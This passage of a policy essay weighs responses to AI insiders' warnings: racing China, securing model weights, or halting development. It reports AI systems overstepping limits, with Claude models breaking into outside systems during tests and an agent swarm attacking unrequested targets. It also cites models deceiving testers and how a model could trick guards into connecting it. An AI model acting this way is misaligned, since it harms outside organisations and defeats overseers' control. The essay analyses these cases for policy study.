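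The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the ability that worries Washington most. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from AISI's estimate of six to ten through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai as the best open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, found that the gap had broadly held. On new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

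| Who measured | What | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

A model that is only a few months behind can perform much worse. In a joint British and American test of hacking ability in July, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI similarly judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

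Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public test data and by eight to ten months on those with private data. One likely reason is that developers can train models towards tests they have seen.

If American companies stopped advancing and Chinese companies kept up their present pace, the Chinese companies would match today's best released American model in about three months on Raschka's measure, and in six or seven months in cybersecurity. The United States would then be level or still ahead after a three-month halt, but behind after a twelve-month one. The argument therefore depends heavily on the length of the halt, which neither Trump nor Johnson specified in these remarks.

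The comparison covers only models that outsiders can use, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private. If American companies are holding back more progress than Chinese ones, the true lead is longer than the measured one. The figures also compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, so a strong closed Chinese model would not count towards the open-weight score.

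Another American advantage is computing power. Even a patriotic Chinese column, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She, 2026), concedes that the country's developers are at a disadvantage in chips and money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) dismisses "China will assuredly catch us" as too simple, because the long-run outcome depends more on revenue and investment than on ability. Closed companies may also learn from their users' feedback in ways that open-weight developers cannot. A chip shortage is a bigger obstacle to surpassing an existing model than to matching it, because surpassing it probably needs larger training runs. However, Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers works against this advantage.

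American companies also accuse Chinese ones of relying on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. In the column, She Zongming mentions action by three US security agencies, complaints from Anthropic and a report by OpenAI on its efforts to stop distillation. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from original work on the model's architecture. The columnist argues that K3.1 Pro supports Moonshot's account, since it improved on K3 after Anthropic had tightened its defences. This is some evidence for that account, but an outsider cannot tell how much distillation the defences prevented.

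The dispute matters because politicians who say Chinese progress is mostly theft cannot easily argue that China would surge ahead as soon as the United States paused. If Chinese developers depend on the outputs of American models, a US halt would eventually leave them with nothing new to copy, and they would slow down too. If they do not depend on those outputs, they could keep advancing beyond the most capable American models.

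Faster AI research could make even a short lead valuable. If models soon do most of the work of building their successors, a company three months ahead might greatly extend its lead in that time. This is the best reason to worry about a brief halt. Coxon warned about the same development, so an official who makes this argument has accepted Coxon's claim about what AI will be able to do.

### Whether a Chinese lead is worse than the danger

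The harm from losing the lead could be small or very large. By one measure, downloads of open-weight models, the United States has already lost it. Chinese models took 17.1% of worldwide downloads over a year and American models took 15.8%, according to a study by MIT and Hugging Face that Phoenix cites. This kind of loss means American companies have fewer customers and less influence. But a government that controlled an AI far more capable than people might be able to disable another country's weapons and networks and dictate terms to it.

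Only an outcome near that extreme could outweigh a real risk of human extinction, and it requires an AI that is both enormously powerful and obedient. An official who fears this outcome has accepted an insider's claim that AI could become that powerful, but rejected the claim that people might be unable to control it. If nobody can control the system, the first country to build it causes the disaster, and it matters much less which country that is.

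Trump's remark that winning would help with the risks is a partial answer. A country could use its lead to build defences, test its models more carefully and set standards that others adopt. But testing takes time, so the country would have to slow down at some point, and it could never do so if any slowing meant losing the race.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this trade-off in "Racing to the precipice", which they first circulated in 2013. In their model, several developers race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise everybody suffers a disaster.

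A developer gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Take the case where the developers know one another's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage over the runner-up *d*. The steps are as follows:

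1. The leader chooses safety *s*.
2. To win, the runner-up must choose a level below *s − d*. Winning in this way is worth almost *s − d* to it.
3. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The runner-up therefore cuts its own safety and wins whenever *s − d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than *d/e*.
5. The leader knows this, so it chooses *s = d/e*, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

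In the model, when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity raises safety to 0.5. By this logic, protecting the American lead, as a hawk wants, and improving relations with Beijing, as a diplomat wants, would both make AI safer.

Safety falls as the number of developers rises. If no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *m*, then each of *n* developers chooses a safety level of *m/(ne)*, capped at 1. Below that cap, doubling the number of developers halves the safety level each one chooses.

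Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also concluded that knowing more about capabilities increases the danger. With two developers and both *m* and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows the capabilities. It averages 67% when everyone does, because the average lead is only a third and a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Today's benchmark rankings make much of this information public.

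The model supports the worry behind the race argument, since a developer that unilaterally chooses too much safety loses. It gives less support to a policy of not slowing down, because a leader with a big enough lead can choose full safety and still win, and even a small lead allows some safety. The model also leaves out the options of stopping or signing an enforceable agreement. It assumes exactly one winner, whose choice determines the outcome for everyone, whereas real companies release AI models every few months and can change their approach between releases.

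### A worked example

A halt is worth its cost when

*fall in catastrophe risk > added chance of losing the lead × relative harm of losing it.*

"Relative harm" means the harm of a Chinese lead as a fraction of the harm of the catastrophe. The chance includes only the increase caused by a halt, because the United States might lose its lead without one. If China would be more careless in the lead than the United States, that belongs in the catastrophe risk on the left, and including it on the right as well would count it twice.

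The numbers in the table are invented to show how the comparison works. In the first row, a three-month US halt gives researchers time to cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but it adds a 10% chance of losing the lead. Losing the lead is assumed to be a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, so the added chance is as bad as a 1-percentage-point rise in the risk of catastrophe. The halt cuts that risk by 2 points, so it is worth doing.

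| Invented case | Fall in risk | Added chance of losing the lead | Relative harm | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month US halt | 2 points | 10% | 0.1 | 1 point | Halt |
| The same, judged by someone more afraid of China | 2 points | 10% | 0.5 | 5 points | No halt |
| Twelve-month US halt | 3 points | 60% | 0.1 | 6 points | No halt |
| Twelve-month halt that China joins | 5 points | 10% | 0.1 | 1 point | Halt |

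People who agree on every fact in the first two rows can still disagree about the halt because they disagree about how bad a Chinese lead would be, and measuring the gap won't settle that question.

The race argument is strongest if a halt would do little to reduce the risk. If American companies stop and a Chinese company builds the same uncontrollable system three months later, the halt has delayed the danger by three months and removed almost none of it. Such a halt isn't worth even a small chance of losing the lead. A unilateral halt reduces the risk only if researchers learn something useful during it or if it persuades China to join. Advocates of a halt have to argue that one of these would happen, not only that the danger is enormous.

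### The critics and the replies

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the idea of an AI race in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018). They distinguished the dangers of a real race, such as cutting corners on safety, from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that talk of winning at all costs can discourage the cooperation that safety needs and push others into racing, even if nobody was racing before. They also warned that a winner could hold far too much power, and recommended describing AI as a shared project for the common good.

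RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) describes a September article in which China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out two American models, Claude Mythos and ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber, for their hacking abilities. The article supports the obvious reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. But they could fairly cite it too, because Chen was reacting to American products that American officials promote as weapons in a contest, and those officials can now quote him in turn. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) makes the related argument that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as cover for escalating rivalry with Beijing.

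If talk of a race matters politically, it should change which AI rules people support. There seems to be no adequate experiment on this, meaning one that describes AI policy as a race with China to a random half of a large sample, asks everyone about specific rules, and reports the difference. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a similar experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They varied what people read about a US–China arms race in AI, then asked about military investment and cooperation with China. Neither question was about rules for AI companies, so the experiment didn't measure the effect on support for them, and it took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released. Even a good experiment on the public would be weak evidence of how officials respond.

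"The Manhattan Trap", a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that appeared around the turn of 2025, argues that the usual reason for racing China to superintelligence is actually a reason not to race. That reason is that the first country to have superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. If this is true, and governments know it, China would have good reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeded. A hurried project would also be more likely to lose control of the superintelligence it built. If the project did succeed, whoever ran it would have enough power to threaten American democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to hold back together, and that each would prefer this if it could trust the other to do the same.

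One reply is that each side would need to check what the other is training, which is hard to do inside a data centre. Another is that China's leaders may not believe in superintelligence. It is jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese AI companies now expect AI to match people but not to go far beyond them. If officials think the same, they won't see the shared danger on which Katzke and Futerman's bargain depends, but they also won't be racing towards superintelligence, so Washington has less reason to rush there first. The Qiushi essay suggests that at least some people near the top do take the possibility seriously, which makes both a bargain and a Chinese push for superintelligence more plausible.

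The most unexpected critic of this view was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has more to lose from a halt than almost anyone. In a September post backing Amodei's call for a slower pace, he wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He asked for the government's help with international coordination, a request that fits the last row of the invented table much better than the first.

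He is easy to doubt because, as She Zongming observes, the big American companies kept releasing flagship models in quick succession while calling for a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol that same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google followed in October with Gemini 4 Argon. This may be hypocrisy, but it is also what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts for companies that would each prefer a slower race and cannot slow down alone. Because the American companies are one another's closest rivals, one that paused for three months would fall behind two or three of the others before Moonshot caught up with it. That part of the pressure to keep going does not come from fear of China.

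## The view that warnings call for tighter security

An official can believe an insider's warning and still want American companies to keep building. If frontier models are about to become as powerful as Coxon says, anyone who steals one gains the same power, so the models, the chips and the staff all need protection. Supporters of this view don't think protection slows development. They argue that being first is of little use if a rival can quickly copy the result.

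### A former insider's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case early and in detail in "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay he released on 4 June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex office work at least as well as people, was only a few years away, and that huge numbers of such systems could then do a decade of research in one year. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But the security argument doesn't depend on exact dates, only on models becoming very valuable before anyone has secured them.

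The essay's security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, covers model weights and algorithmic secrets, the research ideas that make training work better. Aschenbrenner thought stealing the secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He complained that Washington's export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold while American labs leaked ideas worth just as much.

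He argued that tighter security would also help safety by protecting the American lead. His worst fear was that a spy would steal the weights of a model able to do AI research by itself, just before such models began to improve rapidly. China could then start the same process at once, and neither country would have time for precautions. He thought the United States could spend, say, six extra months on safety research if it led by a year or two, but not if it led by only a month or two.

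Aschenbrenner acknowledged that security slows research. A company that slows by 10% may fall behind its competitors, so he wanted every lab to accept the slowdown. He argued that the country would be better off with 90% of the speed and the secrets intact than with full speed and everything stolen.

The 10% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If American developers worked at 90% of their Chinese rivals' pace, a three-month lead would last 30 months. At half the pace, it would last six. Security protects the lead only if it slows the rival, by preventing theft, more than it slows the leader. According to the post *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, security good enough to stop a state would slow research "a lot", including research on safety.

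Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that labs that kept their secrets would be years ahead. China's short lag in late 2026 fits his prediction. But the lag could also be short because Chinese researchers made most of the discoveries themselves or relied on distillation, and physical security at American labs would prevent neither.

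### A strategy that expects China to keep up

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, but they want to guard it against different people. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They reject leaving AI unrestricted. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. They oppose a government project to build superintelligence first because they think China would act before it succeeded.

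They propose deterrence instead, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tries to gain dominance through AI endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference, then through open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. If every country expects this response, none should try to gain dominance this way.

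| | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whom security should stop | Chinese intelligence services at full effort | Terrorists, and insiders who would leak a model on principle |
| What it protects | A long American lead | The world, from weapons in the hands of rogue groups |
| Where China ends up | Well behind | Roughly level, and open to sabotage as the US is |
| AI that rapidly improves itself | Go through it with time to spare | Deter any country from starting it |

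They have practical doubts about stopping China's best spies. Doing so could take years of extreme effort. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and they would take their skills abroad if they lost their jobs. A heavily fortified laboratory would also look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and might provoke the sabotage its builders feared.

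MAIM is hard to combine with building fast. If deterrence works, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, which is close to what advocates of a halt want, except that foreign hackers would enforce it. A country can also deter only the projects it can detect, so MAIM has the same verification problem as a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies can supply some of the information and that the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept inspections. They may be right, but a threat strong enough to get inspectors into data centres could support a treaty just as well.

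### How the main instruments work

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how to stop the theft of model weights and set out five security levels. Each level adds measures to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice everywhere; weights kept on a few monitored systems |
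| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access; software that lets staff use weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight layers |

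Limiting the rate at which data can leave the hardware helps because it gives guards more time to notice a theft. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief can copy them in less than half an hour over a link of 10 gigabits a second. At one megabyte a second, copying takes about 23 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it very useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

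RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that companies would probably need the national-security agencies' help to reach it. No company met even SL3 a year later, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). One reason may be that companies pay for security while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes this point in calling for public funding. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

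*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements that would let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, without committing their employers. Under the draft, the most sensitive models would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and cut off from outside networks. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues concede that this might prevent companies from training one model across several distant sites.

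Aschenbrenner thought research ideas were the most urgent asset to protect, and they are harder to guard than model weights, which are files in known places. Research ideas are spread across code, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them.

Export controls limit how many advanced chips a rival can use to train and run models. Hendrycks and colleagues would extend the existing licences to require sellers to name the chips, the buyer and any later transfer, and would have inspectors visit the site to count the chips. A chip's response time could also help to prove its location. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip responds to a server at a known location within 10 milliseconds, the round trip means it cannot be more than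 about 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers could together show which country the chip is in.

The government can use the same licensing power to allow sales abroad as well as block them. The U.S. Department of Commerce let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and said the sales would promote American AI dominance.

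The draft SL5 standard sorts employees into five tiers by what they can access. People in the top tiers would go through interviews and reference checks, work under close monitoring and accept restrictions after they leave. Two people would have to approve any critical operation. Companies can do only part of this alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want to loosen laws that limit background checks, and Aschenbrenner pointed out that only a government can threaten someone with prison for leaking.

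Vetting could make insider warnings rarer. A security officer would see an employee who thinks the whole enterprise is reckless as a risk, along with a former employee who describes an unreleased model to a journalist. Security rules would probably still allow a departing employee to post a warning in general terms, but they might block the release of test results that would let an official check it, unless they included a protected route to the government.

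A company can give defenders a head start by offering a model with strong hacking skills first to people who run and repair important software, so that they find the flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The company checks these users' identities and cuts off anyone who misuses the model. The head start is temporary. A defender who had used Claude Mythos 5 from the first day would have had about five months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which hacks about as well.

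### Working through "hack anything"

Coxon warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". On its own, this is a claim about capability, and he was well placed to make it because he worked on the team that handled pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He also made a claim about control, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) summarised as a warning that such models could become too powerful to control. His third claim, according to Fortune, was about conduct, that Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating their competitors than about safety.

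Suppose a company has just finished a model that can break into most corporate networks.

| Claim | Security measure that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can break into almost anything | Weight security and chip controls keep it from hostile users for a while; early access lets defenders repair flaws | Approved users can still misuse it, and rivals will build their own |
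| Control: the model may attack without orders | An isolated network contains it while staff run tests | The model still has the same tendencies, and the company will want to connect it one day |
| Conduct: the company is cutting corners | Compulsory security standards, with inspections and penalties | Rules about theft do not cover rushed safety tests or reckless training |

For the conduct claim, a written standard is not enough. RAND studied how regulators enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and concluded that a working system also needs capable leadership, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement.

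Security measures address the capability claim best, and officials already know how to handle hacking. An official who tightens access to the model can therefore truthfully say that he acted on Coxon's warning, but he will have addressed the part that worried Coxon least. According to SiliconANGLE, Coxon resigned over AI that improves itself, and that can go wrong even if nobody steals the model.

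### Why security is easier for officials than a halt

Officials can support tighter security without changing their views on China. Those who believe the US is in an AI race with China see a halt in development as helping China, but they can support protecting model weights and chips because it helps the US keep its position. Even an official who thinks Coxon is exaggerating can support these measures, because commercial espionage is reason enough for them.

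The government also already has agencies that could tighten security. The Commerce Department licenses exports, and the National Security Agency knows how state hackers work. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their chip scheme around the existing export-control bureau so that officials could introduce it quickly. A halt, by contrast, would need a new law, a definition of which training runs it covers and someone to check them.

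Companies have less reason to resist tighter security, since they can keep training and selling models, and they want to protect their own property anyway. But export controls reduce chip makers' sales, and Anthropic temporarily lost two products under the June 2026 export order.

Securing a laboratory takes much longer than issuing a security order, which officials can do within days. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies must plan secure buildings and hardware years ahead, because nobody can add them at short notice. A president who responds to a warning by ordering tighter security therefore gets the credit immediately, but most of the protection comes later, if a successor keeps funding the work.

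### What securitisation theory predicts

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered a more general explanation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how an issue comes to count as a security threat, and called the process securitisation. It has three steps:

1. A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a "referent object", such as a nation.
2. An audience accepts this.
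3. Acceptance makes room for urgent measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

In this theory, calling something a security threat is a "speech act", which means that the words perform an action, as a promise does, as well as describing something. The threat need not be military, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) also lists environmental, economic, societal and political threats. Léonard and Kaunert emphasise the second step, convincing the audience, because a speaker who fails to do so has only attempted securitisation.

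An insider's warning that everyone may die fits the first step, but the insider is an employee who holds no political office. E-International Relations criticizes the classic form of the theory for giving political leaders the main role in naming threats. If they do have that role, Coxon needed a politician to take up his warning, and a politician who does so can change the referent object. Coxon spoke about the survival of humanity, but a president is more used to speaking about the survival of the United States. The dangers to a nation are spies, foreign rivals and terrorists, so the natural remedies are secrecy, export controls and vetting.

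*Against Aschenbrenner* applies this idea to Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", drawing on work by Nathan Sears. Sears argued that governments failed to remove the great dangers of the twentieth century because appeals to defend the nation won out over appeals to protect humanity. On this reading, Aschenbrenner described a dangerous rivalry and also made it more likely by treating AI as a national weapon.

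Security measures and a halt would both be exceptional measures, so the theory alone does not favour one over the other. The prediction depends on the referent object, meaning what officials want to protect. They will guard AI if they want to protect the nation, but will be more willing to limit it if they want to protect humanity. The cyberattack threshold in the June 2026 executive order fits the prediction for officials who want to protect the nation.

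But securitisation theory fits opposite outcomes a little too easily. If officials act, it can count that as successful securitisation, and if Trump calls the danger a hoax, it can explain the failure by saying that the most important audience rejected the warning. The theory is testable only if someone specifies the audience and the referent object (the thing said to be under threat) before the government responds.

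### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stressed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. It announced a team on criminal misuse and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. Yet Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start.

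The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treated the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science agency as a turn towards military and national-security uses. But Kyle kept loss of control within the UK institute's scope. Ten days after the announcement, he told MPs that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's later work supports him. In 2026 it published a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during its tests of Claude Mythos 5, a subject a safety institute would study.

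Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name. Companies kept submitting models for testing, but the duties that the Action Plan added were about national security, so there is less evidence than in Britain that the study of uncontrollable models remained part of the institute's work.

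Testing therefore changed much less than the vocabulary did, at least in Britain. The new vocabulary may still affect how the results are used. Scientists at a security institute can find that a model deceives its testers, but they report to ministers who have said the institute exists to deal with criminals and hostile states.

### The model as the intruder

The main objection to tighter security is that it guards against theft but does nothing about a model that misbehaves where it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Nobody had stolen the models. An evaluation company had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access but had mistakenly left them connected.

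Supporters of tighter security can cite the same cases, because a properly isolated network would have prevented all four. Aschenbrenner made this point in 2024, when he called security the first line of defence against uncontrolled AI and said people would feel stupid if a superintelligence went rogue and they had not first tested it in isolation. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model as an insider threat. They expect defences against spies to protect against much of this threat, but their first draft has no measures specifically for such a model.

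Isolation becomes less reassuring as models improve. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, some of whom said that unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A model that can trick the people guarding it may persuade them to connect it to a network, or hide a flaw in code that they later run elsewhere. Some staff wanted training to stop completely, while others thought they could control the models.

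The better reply is that any later limit depends on securing the weights. Once a model's weights are on the internet or in a foreign government's hands, no American order can withdraw the model, and a thief could keep training it during a halt. RAND similarly says of SL2, its second-lowest security level, that keeping the weights on a few monitored systems is a prerequisite for many other kinds of control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* combines security with limits on training. Companies would report their security arrangements and give notice of large training runs, and the government would halt runs that broke the rules.

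This is a strong argument for putting security before other measures, though not for dropping them. It also undercuts the claim that security and speed never conflict. Aschenbrenner warned that if superintelligence came within reach before the labs were secure, the country would have to either press ahead and hand it to China or wait until the security work was done.

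## The view that warnings call for binding limits or a halt

Better security does not help much if the danger is the company's own model, so some people want the government to limit what companies may build. Senator Bernie Sanders would stop work on the largest models immediately. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would slow it down by agreement. A coalition of advocacy groups wants mandatory safety standards but has not asked for a halt or a slowdown.

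### Three demands

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill on 23 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon's resignation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as either an AI system that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban both permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department has rules and a process for reviewing models. People who evade the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

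Sanders relied directly on what insiders had said, telling reporters that it would be "irresponsible" to let the industry continue when its own leaders admit that control is slipping away from them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the ban would cover "precursor characteristics", such as an AI's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. This is very broad, since today's models arguably match people at a wide range of tasks already, and some have deceived their testers. Depending on how strictly regulators interpreted the ban, it could apply to products now on sale or to nothing yet built.

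Some current employees want the ban anyway. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the present path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill, though he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right" as well as extremely wrong.

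In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development but rejected a halt. "Pacing does not mean halting model training," he wrote on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

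His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with their governments' support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

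Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This was a considerable change of mind for Amodei. In January he had thought a slowdown was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). His stated reasons were that competition with other countries doesn't excuse recklessness and that companies need governments to coordinate across borders. By December he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues. Altman has not asked the government to halt AI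 training either.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the coalition asked for rules that "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Independent audits would be compulsory both before a company used a model internally and before it sold one. States could still pass stricter laws. Twenty organisations signed, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, along with five individuals. One of the five was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly.

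The coalition called these demands a "minimum threshold", so signing doesn't imply opposition to a halt. One signatory, the Future of Life Institute, had organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. The Alliance for Secure AI also signed, but a week later it declined to endorse Sanders's ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

### Whether to believe the insiders

These positions share the argument that the people best placed to observe the models are reporting a danger, and that no company can deal with it by stopping alone. Its rivals would carry on, because only a government can bind all the companies at once.

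Insiders may be wrong about the danger. They see unreleased models and internal test results, so they know more than outsiders about what the models can do and how carefully the company behaves, but nobody has experience predicting human extinction. Insiders who warn the public are also a selected group, because someone who thinks the danger is negligible has no reason to resign in public, and someone who thinks it is overwhelming may never have taken the job.

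Earlier alarms are also a reason for caution. The 2023 letter asked for a pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but training continued and no catastrophe followed. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

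The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a more general case for extra time. At each stage, developers have to learn enough to make the next generation safe before they build it. Human researchers are too few and too slow to do all of this research, and although AI systems can do some of it, even automated research takes time.

An official needs more confidence in the insiders' warnings to justify a halt than to justify compulsory testing. Testing is worth having even if the insiders are probably wrong, because it would help show whether they are. A halt would sacrifice a great deal if they are wrong. An official who is unsure therefore has good reason to start with the coalition's demands. Advocates of a halt can reply that clear evidence might come only from an accident too large to undo.

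### Why companies do not stop alone

Coxon complained that OpenAI and Anthropic put competition before safety. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a post by someone who missed the July letter while on holiday and regretted not signing it, adds that the companies need to pay off debts and justify their valuations.

A simple game with invented payoffs shows the problem. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and the table gives one company's payoffs.

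| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

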